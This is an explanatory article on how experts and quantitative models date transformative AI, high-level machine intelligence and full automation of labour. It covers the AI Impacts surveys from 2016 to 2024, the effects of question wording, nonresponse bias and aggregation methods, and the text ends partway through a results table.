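# Expert forecasts that place transformative AI after 2050, and how dates from models are compared with them

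## What is being dated, and what a crossing date is

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will match or overtake people come mostly from two kinds of work. Some researchers ask experts, or people with a good record at forecasting, when they expect machines to reach a described level of ability. Others build quantitative models that project something measurable, such as the computing power a laboratory can afford, and find the year in which it reaches the level they think advanced AI requires. Model builders often cite agreement with experts as support for their own dates, but this is weak support unless both dates refer to the same event.

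Small changes in how the event is described can move the forecast date by decades. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, polled researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2042, and a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results. The two dates are 56 years apart, though most readers would take the descriptions to mean the same thing. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so wide.

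### The terms

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the survey's name for the version about tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the previous round of the same survey, defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A single task that doesn't meet this standard is enough to delay HLMI. A machine that operates as well as a surgeon but at ten times the cost would fall short. Respondents were asked to leave out anything for which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

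Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the version about occupations. An occupation counts as fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. The machines only have to be feasible to build, even if nobody has built them. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

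An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. FAOL should then arrive before HLMI or close to it. Grace and colleagues make this argument and call the gap between the two forecasts surprising, though they grant that people can dispute how tasks and occupations relate.

A forecaster might date when a task becomes feasible for machines, when businesses adopt the machines, or when the economy changes as a result. Truck driving, one of the occupations in the survey, becomes feasible in the year when somebody could build a system that drives any route more cheaply than a driver does. Adoption comes later and depends on licences, insurers and the replacement of existing fleets. The effect on the economy comes later still, and its size depends on the driver's share of the cost of moving goods. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues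 (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, treat capability, deployment and societal transformation as separate targets. They attribute much of the apparent disagreement over dates to differences in definition and target, but note that a good deal of disagreement remains among people who use the same definition and target.

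Feasibility and adoption are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts the survey's wording. (They say that language models did most of the drafting and people checked the facts.) An online essay, *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, also attributes a lag between HLMI and FAOL to the time between feasibility and adoption, citing cost, law and perhaps a preference for human workers, although its author expects the lag to be slight. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents also took the FAOL question to be about adoption. If enough of them did, 2098 is partly a date for adoption.

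Transformative AI (TAI) means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't specify which tasks the AI can do. TAI could come before HLMI if systems that automate scientific research changed the world while people still did other jobs, such as wiring houses. It could also come long after HLMI if firms and governments were slow to use what was feasible.

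Forecasters treat AI's abilities and its economic effects differently when asked about each. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and colleagues presented three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 to economists, AI specialists, members of the public and superforecasters (generalist forecasters selected for their accuracy on earlier, mostly short-range questions). Even in the rapid scenario, only the AI industry insiders expected economic growth above 4% a year, according to *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investor's commentary on the study. Rich economies have grown that fast before without people calling it a revolution. The forecasts cover only a few years, so they don't rule out a later transformation, but they show that a person can expect very capable machines soon and TAI much later, or not at all.

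Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most loosely defined of these labels, and a date for AGI means little without its author's definition. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. "Most" is a much weaker requirement than the "every" in HLMI, so a consistent forecaster would date AGI in this sense no later than HLMI. In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. This definition mentions neither work nor cost. Of those polled, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. A sample that small is weak evidence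 about the field as a whole, but a person can consistently believe that AGI in the Cybernews sense is already here and that HLMI is decades away. AI Impacts did not ask about AGI directly in its 2016, 2022 or 2023 surveys, according to *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, so a headline that draws an "AGI date" from them gives the date of a different event.

### From a single year to a distribution

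An arrival distribution gives, for each year t, the probability F(t) that the defined event has happened by then. F never decreases, because an event that has happened by one year has also happened by every later year. The median date is the year in which F reaches 50%, so "even odds by 2042" gives one point on the curve. The quartiles are the years in which F reaches 25% and 75%, and half of the probability lies between them.

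Respondents can't write down a full probability curve, so surveyors ask for a few points on it. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's answers. This curve always approaches 100% over time, so the fitted forecasts can't include a chance that the event never happens.

The following distribution is invented, as a forecaster might state it in 2026.

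| By the end of | Probability that the event has happened |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% |
| 2035 | 25% |
| 2045 | 50% |
| 2050 | 58% |
| 2065 | 75% |
| 2100 | 90% |

The median date is 2045, which is the date a newspaper would report, but the forecaster also gives a 42% chance that the event comes after 2050 or never. The curve is lopsided, with the lower quartile ten years before the median and the upper quartile twenty years after it. Many arrival distributions have this shape because an event that has not yet happened cannot come earlier than now, but there is no limit on how late it can come. Two people with medians of 2045 and 2055 may therefore disagree very little about whether the event falls after 2050, even though their medians are on opposite sides of that year.

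Charts of survey results can show several kinds of spread that look alike. The quartiles of a combined distribution show the uncertainty about the date in the combined forecast. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* shows disagreement among the experts by shading the band that holds the middle half of individual respondents' curves. A confidence interval around the average measures only how precisely the sample estimates the average opinion, and it shrinks as more people reply. Grace and colleagues warn that their interval for 2023 is narrower than the one for 2022 because the sample was larger, and that the respondents' predictions had not converged.

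### Forecasts with a condition attached

An unconditional forecast covers all possible futures, including those in which the event never happens. A forecast conditional on arrival before 2100 excludes futures in which the event has not happened by then and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If F(t) is the unconditional probability of arrival by year t, the conditional probability is F(t) divided by F(2100), so the conditional median is the year in which F reaches half of its value at 2100.

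For the distribution in the table, the condition moves the median two years earlier, to around 2043, when the curve passes 45%, half of 90%. The change can be much larger for a more doubtful forecaster. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance of arrival by 2050 and 40% by 2100. Her conditional median is 2050, because 20% is half of 40%. Her unconditional forecast has no median this century, because she thinks the event will probably not happen before 2100. The date 2050 describes her view correctly only with the condition attached. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which presents a panel survey from April and May 2026, gives AGI dates with this condition, so a reader needs the panel's probability of arrival before 2100 next to them.

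Other conditions are less visible. Respondents who dated HLMI were asked to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but the questions about FAOL had no such preamble. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% by 2042 if science continues undisturbed and 10% if a war or other disaster interrupts it. If she gives an interruption a 20% chance, her unconditional probability for 2042 is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%, so her unconditional median is later than 2042. A model that extends a trend relies on a similar assumption, often unstated, that whatever drives the trend will continue.

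### Crossing dates

Quantitative models often use a threshold to date an event. The modeller picks a quantity X, projects its value X(t) for future years, and chooses a level K at which the event is assumed to occur. The crossing date is the first year t in which X(t) is at least K.

The simplest case is growth at a steady rate. If X starts at X₀ in 2026 and doubles every d years, it reaches the threshold K after d × log₂(K/X₀) years. If K is 1,024 times the starting value, X needs ten doublings, so a doubling time of two years puts the crossing date at 2046. A doubling time of three years moves it to 2056. Making the threshold four times as high adds only two doublings, which moves the date from 2046 to 2050 at the original pace. An error in the doubling time therefore adds up over every doubling, but the date depends only on the logarithm of the threshold. Uncertainty about K still matters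 when it spans many powers of ten. A threshold about a million times higher adds twenty doublings and moves the date from 2046 to 2086.

A modeller who is unsure of X or K can turn the single date into an arrival distribution. This is usually done by drawing many combinations of growth path and threshold, in proportion to how likely the modeller thinks each one is, and recording the crossing year for each. The share of draws that have crossed by year t is the model's F(t), and draws in which growth stalls below the threshold count as "never". For example, if the modeller is sure of the two-year doubling time but gives equal weight to the three thresholds whose crossing dates were 2046, 2050 and 2086, the median date is 2050, and 2086 has a third of the probability.

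The threshold can depend on judgement as much as any survey answer does. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that one of its forecasters lowered his requirement for automated coding. He had set the requirement as the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that an AI system must complete with 80% reliability. He cut his median estimate of that length from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. On a plain exponential trend with a doubling time of about four months, dividing the threshold by three brings the crossing date forward by a little over six months, not counting any change in the trend itself.

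A crossing date also depends on which event its threshold represents. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations of recent trends that put the automation of months-long AI research projects at mid-2028. Someone could consistently accept that date and the survey's 2042 and 2098, because AI research is one kind of work, while HLMI and FAOL cover all of it. To get from mid-2028 to a date for TAI, a forecaster needs a further argument about how much faster research would go and what would still hold it up. Every model contains a similar step. A projection may be right about when a laboratory can afford a certain amount of computing, but the event may not occur that year, because computing was not the only thing missing or K was the wrong level.

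### Why anyone compares the dates

No one can check forecasts of TAI, HLMI or FAOL against outcomes, which is how people learn to trust a weather model. None of these events has happened, and by the time one does and a forecast of its date can be scored, the forecast will no longer be needed. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Modellers can test parts of their work, such as whether X has grown as projected, but they can't test whether K marks the arrival of the event until the event happens.

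Expert judgement is the most obvious substitute. AI researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, so their guesses carry some weight. Grace and colleagues caution that these researchers are not experts in forecasting and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect the date. They treat the predictions as one piece of evidence, not as a reliable guide to the truth. A modeller who compares a crossing date with a survey median is therefore checking one untested judgement against another. A large mismatch can still prompt both sides to look for a bottleneck that the model omits or a trend that the experts have not noticed. A match adds support only to the extent that the experts are good judges of the question and reached their date by a different method from the model's.

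## Surveys of AI researchers since 2012

AI researchers have been surveyed at least seven times since 2012 about when they expect human-level machines. The combined date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) stayed close to 2060 from 2016 to 2022, then fell to 2047 in 2023 and to 2042 in December 2024. The combined date for full automation of labor (FAOL) has varied far more and has never been earlier than 2098. How much weight these dates deserve depends on who was invited, how many replied and which event the question described.

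### The surveys of 2012 to 2019

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the earliest of the seven surveys in 2012 and 2013 and published it as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited 549 people from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of those invited, 170 (31%) replied, and their median date for a 50% chance was 2040.

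Müller and Bostrom also called their event high-level machine intelligence, but they meant a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This requires much less than the "every task" of later surveys, so their date of 2040 is not a forecast of the same event. The mix of respondents also made the result earlier. Attendees of the AGI conferences, who presumably think AGI is worth working on now, gave 72 of the 170 replies. Their median was 2040, compared with 2050 for the 29 most-cited authors who replied.

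Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, and her co-authors drew their 2016 sample from publication records instead, so selection did not depend on an interest in the distant future. They invited all 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The survey introduced the definition of HLMI that requires machines to be able to do every task, and the separate questions about occupations that lead up to FAOL. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 and of FAOL by 2138.

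In 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee asked people attending three AI conferences when AI could automate given shares of the tasks that people are currently paid to do. They released the results in 2019 and published them in a journal as *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (2020). The median respondent gave even odds that AI could automate 90% of those tasks within 25 years (about 2043) and 99% within 50 years (about 2068). This 25-year gap may help to explain why definitions that use "every" produce later dates than those that use "most". Forecasts also differed significantly between the conferences, with attendees of the one on human-level AI giving earlier dates. Because the survey had no fixed invitation list, its response rate can't be compared with those of the emailed surveys.

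In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues again surveyed NeurIPS and ICML researchers, and published the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They sent the survey to 2,652 people who had published at either conference in 2018. According to Grace and colleagues, 524 of them (about 20%) took part. Respondents gave even odds that by 2060 machines would be able to do every or almost every task that people can do now. The word "almost" makes this milestone slightly easier to reach than HLMI, but the date is only a year from the 2016 result.

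Zhang and colleagues also wrote again to people who had answered in 2016. Those who replied had put HLMI at 2062 in 2016, close to the result for that whole sample, and three years later they put it at 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so it may be noise. Still, this is the only comparison in these seven surveys that follows the same people over time. The surveys' stable overall forecast of about 2060 is therefore weak evidence that individual researchers kept the same forecasts.

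### The AI Impacts surveys of 2022, 2023 and 2024

AI Impacts has since repeated the 2016 survey three times. In the summer of 2022 it wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, because another survey was using the other half. It received 738 replies, a response rate of 17%.

The October 2023 round surveyed a wider group. AI Impacts found addresses for 20,066 people who had published in 2022 at any of six venues: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Of these addresses, 1,607 failed, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people (15%) replied. In a trial on a tenth of the addresses, people offered $50 replied much more often than those offered nothing, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. The questionnaire took about 16 minutes. Almost all of its questions were the same as in 2016 and 2022,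 according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so changes in wording can't explain much of the change in answers between rounds.

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Its notice, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 round had more respondents. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, again belonging to people who had published at the six venues, and received 2,052 replies (10%). It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 for the analysis.

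| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI, 50% by | FAOL, 50% by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The medians in the last row come from a press report in Portfolio, while those above them come from a peer-reviewed paper. Portfolio's HLMI dates for the earlier rounds are within a year of AI Impacts' own, which is some evidence that it copied the new ones correctly.

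Other sources give slightly different dates for the same surveys, but the differences don't affect which dates fall after 2050. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, as does Portfolio, while Grace and colleagues give 2060. Both AI Impacts' summary and the paper put HLMI 37 years away, which gives 2059 when counted from 2022. A few extra months counted from the middle of the year would give 2060, so the difference is probably rounding. The paper by Grace and colleagues gives the 2016 date for FAOL as both 2136 and 2138. The original 2016 study gave 120 years in its summary and 122 in its results, which would account for both dates.

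### How the dates have moved

The expected wait for HLMI, which the table doesn't show, fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, because the forecast date barely moved while six years passed. If the wait had stayed at 45 years, the 2022 forecast would have been 2067. The wait then fell to 24 years in 2023 and to 18 in December 2024.

The biggest drop came in the roughly 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and two widely signed letters about the dangers of AI. The 2023 survey also added four venues, so the drop could in principle reflect a change in who answered. To check this, Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the two original conferences with those from the added venues. The two groups' HLMI dates differed by about three months and their FAOL dates by about six years. These differences are much too small to explain drops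 of 13 and 48 years, which means that opinion in the field had changed.

The size of the FAOL drop is much less certain. Grace and colleagues tested the change among respondents who had named the year for a given probability, using averages that leave out the most extreme answers. The average HLMI date moved 12.5 years earlier (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 17 years), and the average FAOL date moved 37.5 years earlier (13 to 62). AI Impacts gives each respondent only some of the questions, so far fewer people answer the FAOL question than the totals in the table suggest. The FAOL date is based on 97 people in 2016, 202 in 2022 and 774 in 2023. The move from 2138 to 2164 between the first two rounds may well be just sampling noise.

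Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Their dates came forward by only one year on average, and 11 moved later. Between 2016 and 2023, the dates moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks in the original survey. Nearer dates have less room to move, but a 13-year change in the general forecast is still large when the dates for the expected steps along the way hardly shifted. Respondents may have drawn a broad lesson from ChatGPT that they did not apply task by task, or their answers to the general question may depend more on mood.

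Grace and colleagues also estimate the date a third way, by asking respondents only about the field they know. Each respondent said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level 19 years after 2023, or around 2042. This is close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for FAOL. Most respondents also said that progress had sped up during their careers, so 19 years may be too long. The comparison is rough, because nobody knows what share of research areas would have to reach human level before machines could do every task, and the areas in the survey don't cover all human work.

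The December 2024 answers are nearly two years old as of October 2026, and no respondent had seen any AI system released in 2025 or 2026. The 13-year drop in the HLMI date took less time than that, so 2042 may be a poor guide to what the same researchers would say today. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 22.3% of respondents thought that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, according to Playtech. The middle respondent therefore expected AGI by about 2031, although 52.4% thought that it needed a fundamental breakthrough. This poll can't replace the December 2024 survey, because it had 103 respondents and used a much weaker definition than HLMI.

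### Whom the surveys reach

In each of its four rounds, AI Impacts received no reply from between 79% and 90% of the people it contacted. If their views differ from those of the people who replied, the error could be large. Grace and colleagues consider a response rate of 15% normal for a survey of this size and cite an analysis that predicts around 10% when the invitation list exceeds 20,000 people. This makes the low response rate less suspicious, but the views of the people who didn't reply are still unknown.

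People with strong views about the future of AI may be more likely to respond to the survey. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by describing the topic in its invitations only as "the future of AI progress", although the emails linked to earlier rounds of the survey. Few participants seem to have been enthusiasts, since only 7.6% said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive. But this also means that most of the answers came from people who had not studied the question closely, which weakens the case for treating them as expert judgement.

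Grace and colleagues also compared random samples of 369 people who answered the 2023 survey and 589 who did not, using public information about their gender, region, citations, the year they began a doctorate, and whether they worked in a university or in industry. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

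Such imbalances shift the date only if the missing people would have given different dates. Most of these characteristics, including citations and time in the field, had no statistically significant association with the answers about HLMI. However, for those two comparisons Grace and colleagues divided respondents into quarters of 36 to 65 people, and comparisons between groups that small could easily miss a difference of several years.

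Region was the only factor clearly associated with timing. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They made up about 39% of those who gave both a date and a region. If people in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate, their share of the invitation list was closer to 46%. Correcting for that would make the combined date a little under a year earlier. This calculation is rough because people don't always work where they studied, but it suggests that the regional imbalance in replies has little effect on the combined date.

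The December 2024 survey's authors say it probably underrepresents researchers at the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues from which the survey draws its names. Many of these researchers therefore never receive an invitation. Portfolio reports this caveat and adds that the sample does not represent the AI industry as a whole. Comparing respondents with non-respondents can't reveal this underrepresentation, because both groups come from the same list.

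There is some evidence that the missing researchers think differently. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI could speed up its own development explosively. People who expect such a feedback loop usually expect HLMI sooner, so the gap in the survey sample probably makes the survey dates later. But 25 interviews are too few to show how much later, and Field and colleagues did not ask for HLMI dates.

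Including frontier researchers in proportion to their numbers would not change the result very much. AI Impacts averages its respondents' probability curves. If frontier researchers make up a tenth of the field, the survey misses all of them, and each gives a 90% chance of HLMI by 2042, including them would raise the combined probability for that year from 50% to 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 54%. That would bring the median forward by perhaps two or three years. Moving it by decades would require a reason to give these researchers more weight than others.

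Employees of AI companies may deserve more weight as forecasters because they work with systems before anyone else sees them and know what their employers are about to try. But people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to join a company trying to build it, and once there they often hold shares whose value depends on whether it arrives soon. Both points are plausible, and we can't tell from any of these surveys how far they offset each other.

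The same objection applies, less strongly, to the whole field, since people may choose to work on AI because they expect a great deal from it. Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential, which would make the dates too early. Inviting everyone who published at a conference doesn't correct this, because they all made the same career choice. The lack of frontier researchers probably pushes the surveys' dates later, while asking only people in the field probably pushes them earlier, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

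Working in AI might also lead people to give later dates for occupations. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents in 2023 named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. They most often chose computer and mathematical work, which includes their own (91 answers), ahead of the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). They may be right that research is unusually hard to automate. But they also know its difficulties better than those of nursing or plumbing, so a survey of nurses might well produce a different list.

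### Which medians still fall after 2050

In the latest survey, from December 2024, the median forecast was 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2098 for full automation of labor (FAOL). The FAOL median has been later than 2050 in every round.

The 2022 AI Impacts survey was the last in its series with a median date after 2050 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Its median was 2060, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2076 among a small group they had contacted again, and 2060 among new respondents, whose version of HLMI required only "almost every" task. The 2018 conference survey put the automation of 99% of paid tasks at about 2068 and of 90% at about 2043. In the 2012–13 survey, even the most-cited authors had a median of 2050.

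The December 2024 forecast still gives some chance that HLMI will arrive after 2050. But current claims that AI researchers give even odds of HLMI by around 2060 rely on survey answers from 2022 or earlier.

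## How question wording and averaging change the date

AI Impacts calculated the 2023 survey's overall date for HLMI, 2047, by combining 1,714 sets of answers. Another analyst could have combined them differently and arrived at a different year. The wording of the questions also affected the answers.

### From three answers to a median date

Each respondent supplied three points on a probability curve. AI Impacts asked half of them how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities wording). It asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years wording). It assigned each person a wording at random and used it for their whole questionnaire, according to its methods *FAQ*. The FAOL questions followed the same pattern, except that the last fixed period was 50 years instead of 40. Grace and colleagues call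 this difference a mistake from an earlier survey that they kept for consistency.

Some answers needed tidying first. Grace and colleagues dropped answers in which the probability fell over time, read "2033" as ten years, and entered "never" as 100 million years. They then fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. A gamma curve gives the probability that the event has happened within t years as

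F(t) = (1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)) ∫₀ᵗ sᵏ⁻¹ e^(−s/θ) ds

Here k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. The best fit is the k and θ that minimize the sum of squared differences between the respondent's three probabilities and the curve's values at the same three times.

Finally, Grace and colleagues averaged the curves by taking the mean of all the respondents' probabilities for each year. The published median date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

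### An example with invented respondents

Anna is asked the question with the fixed-probabilities wording and gives a 10% chance within 1.5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 33. Ben is asked with the fixed-years wording and gives a 6.7% chance within 10 years, 12.9% within 20 and 24.2% within 40. Both sets of answers lie on gamma curves with k = 1, where the formula simplifies to F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m) and m is the number of years until the chance reaches 50%. Anna's m is 10 and Ben's is 100, but Ben's comes from extending his curve 60 years past the longest period he was asked about.

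| Years after the survey | Anna | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 7% | 28% |
| 26 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 55 | 98% | 32% | 65% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% | 75% |

The average of Anna's and Ben's probabilities reaches 50% after 26 years, although the midpoint between their dates is 55 years. Anna is nearly certain by year 26, so even a small probability from Ben brings the average to 50%.

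Two people have no middle respondent, so suppose Carla joins Anna and Ben and gives the same answers as Ben. The median respondent's forecast then reaches 50% after 100 years, but the average curve reaches it after 46. If Carla had agreed with Anna instead, the median respondent's forecast would reach 50% after 10 years and the average curve after 17. In both cases, the person in the minority pulls the averaged date towards their own.

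Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 survey for AI Impacts, found that at least half of the people who gave a probability for FAOL within ten years put it at zero. The mean was still 6%, because a minority gave much higher numbers.

Averaging years would be worse than averaging probabilities. The mean answer for the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000, while the median was 70. Three answers of "never" among the roughly 390 people who got that wording would be enough to produce such a mean.

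### Asking for a year or for a probability

People who answer with probabilities give later dates than people who answer with years. For HLMI in 2023, the curves from the half who answered with years (fixed probabilities) reached 50% after 17 years, around 2040. The curves from the half who answered with probabilities (fixed years) reached it after 34 years, around 2057. The wording was assigned at random, so a gap that large is very unlikely to come from a difference in opinion between the two halves. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier rounds. They don't know which wording is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

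The effect also appears for single occupations. Some people gave the year when they thought retail sales would have a 50% chance of being automated, and about 85% of them named 2043 or earlier. Others gave the probability of automation by 2043, and only about half of them put it at 50% or higher.

The difference between the two groups matters for claims about dates after 2050, because the combined HLMI date of 2047 averages one group whose date is well before 2050 with another whose date is after it. The conclusion that opinion moved towards earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 still holds, because even the longer of the two waits, 34 years, is shorter than the 37 years from the combined 2022 answers.

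The median raw answers, before any curve fitting, show both wording effects together.

| Question | Years until 10%, 50% and 90% | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 for FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 | 10%, 30% and 50% |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 | 0%, 2% and 10% |

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is 50 years even among people who named a year for even odds, so curve fitting didn't create it, though fitting does affect its exact size. At least half of the people asked about fixed years gave FAOL a chance of 10% or less by 2073, the last year they were asked about, so any date for their even odds is an extrapolation. The published FAOL date of 2116 is 43 years after 2073, so it depends heavily on curves extended far past the answers.

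### Why FAOL comes so much later than HLMI

The survey also randomly assigned each person to date either HLMI or FAOL, so the gap between the two dates must come mainly from the questions themselves or the context in which they were asked. But because no one dated both, the survey can't show whether the same person would give both dates and stand by them.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL widens at higher probabilities. In the 2023 results, FAOL reaches a 10% probability ten years after HLMI (2037 compared with 2027) and a 50% probability 69 years after it. Many respondents doubt that full automation of occupations will come for a very long time, so the group's FAOL forecast is not simply its HLMI forecast plus a fixed delay.

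Grace and colleagues write "We do not know what accounts for this gap", but they offer several possible explanations. One is that people may not see an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A nurse's tasks include taking blood and updating records, but a respondent might think that the job also requires judging which task matters at a given moment. On that view, a machine could do every listed task and still be unable to do the job. That judgement seems to be a task too, but respondents had only a few minutes to think about it. Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

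The order of the questions could also matter. Before dating FAOL, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. People who dated HLMI didn't have to think of the hardest task. If this explains the gap, the FAOL answers may be better considered, since full automation depends on the hardest case. Alternatively, a vivid example of a difficult job may have made respondents too pessimistic about the rest.

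Another difference is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This can't explain much of the gap on its own. By 2051 the combined chance of HLMI is just over 50%, and the chance of FAOL is 20%. If the two were the same event and a disruption ruled it out completely, respondents would need to put the chance of a disruption by then at 60% or more to account for the whole gap, because a 40% chance of no disruption times a 50% chance of HLMI is 20%. If automation could still happen after a disruption, the chance of a disruption would have to be even higher. The survey didn't cover the chance of a disruption, but 60% seems far too high for a typical AI researcher.

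The researchers' beliefs may also be inconsistent. In 2023 the combined forecast was 27 years for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but 24 years for HLMI, which covers every task. A forecast for every task should not be earlier than the forecast for one of the hardest, although different people answered the two questions, and a machine might outdo human mathematicians without solving a problem that famous. Grace and colleagues treat large wording effects as evidence that even the combined answers are not an accurate guide. They cite an extreme case from a 2023 study led by Ezra Karger, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked.

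Portfolio reports that the December 2024 survey did not settle what causes the gap, though the researchers who ran it think that differences in definitions and wording may explain part of it. Sarma and colleagues present the 2023 gap as an effect of framing, but they describe HLMI as the ability to carry out "most human professions", which is Müller and Bostrom's older definition. A gap between dates for "most" and dates for "every" would need no special explanation. The 2023 gap is puzzling only because both of AI Impacts' questions use "every" or "all".

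### Adamczewski's reanalysis

AI Impacts (2024) published Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers in December 2024. He changed the type of curve, the way of combining people's answers and the treatment of the two questions.

Adamczewski objects that the gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through the three points a respondent gives, and it sometimes misses badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into odds of thousands to 1. The squared-error rule allows this because it treats a difference of a few percentage points the same near 100% as near 50%. Adamczewski judges that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. He tried a different fitting rule, log loss, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. He also tried other standard families of curves, and flexible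 curves of his own design that pass through all three points. None of these changed the combined result much, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

To combine people's forecasts, he took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. He has very low confidence that this is better than the mean, and chose it mainly because taking the median year for each probability gives the same curve. He also considered the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is about 5%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 1%. He couldn't use it because many people's curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single such curve can force the combined figure to 0% or 100%.

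When he kept HLMI and FAOL apart, his methods gave median dates very similar to the published ones. Using medians mostly affects the ends of the curve, moving the early part later and the late part earlier, which makes the curve steeper. This makes the forecast look more confident, even though the experts agree no more than before. They are sharply divided on FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents gives a probability near zero and another gives one near 100%, so a combined forecast of even odds around then matches the views of very few of them.

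Adamczewski's biggest change was to pool the HLMI and FAOL answers before aggregating them, resampling the FAOL answers so that each question had equal weight. His main reason was that readers tend to remember only one date, and separate results let them choose the one they like. He checked 20 articles that cited the survey. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither. The sample is small, but it suggests that the later FAOL date gets far less attention.

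| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
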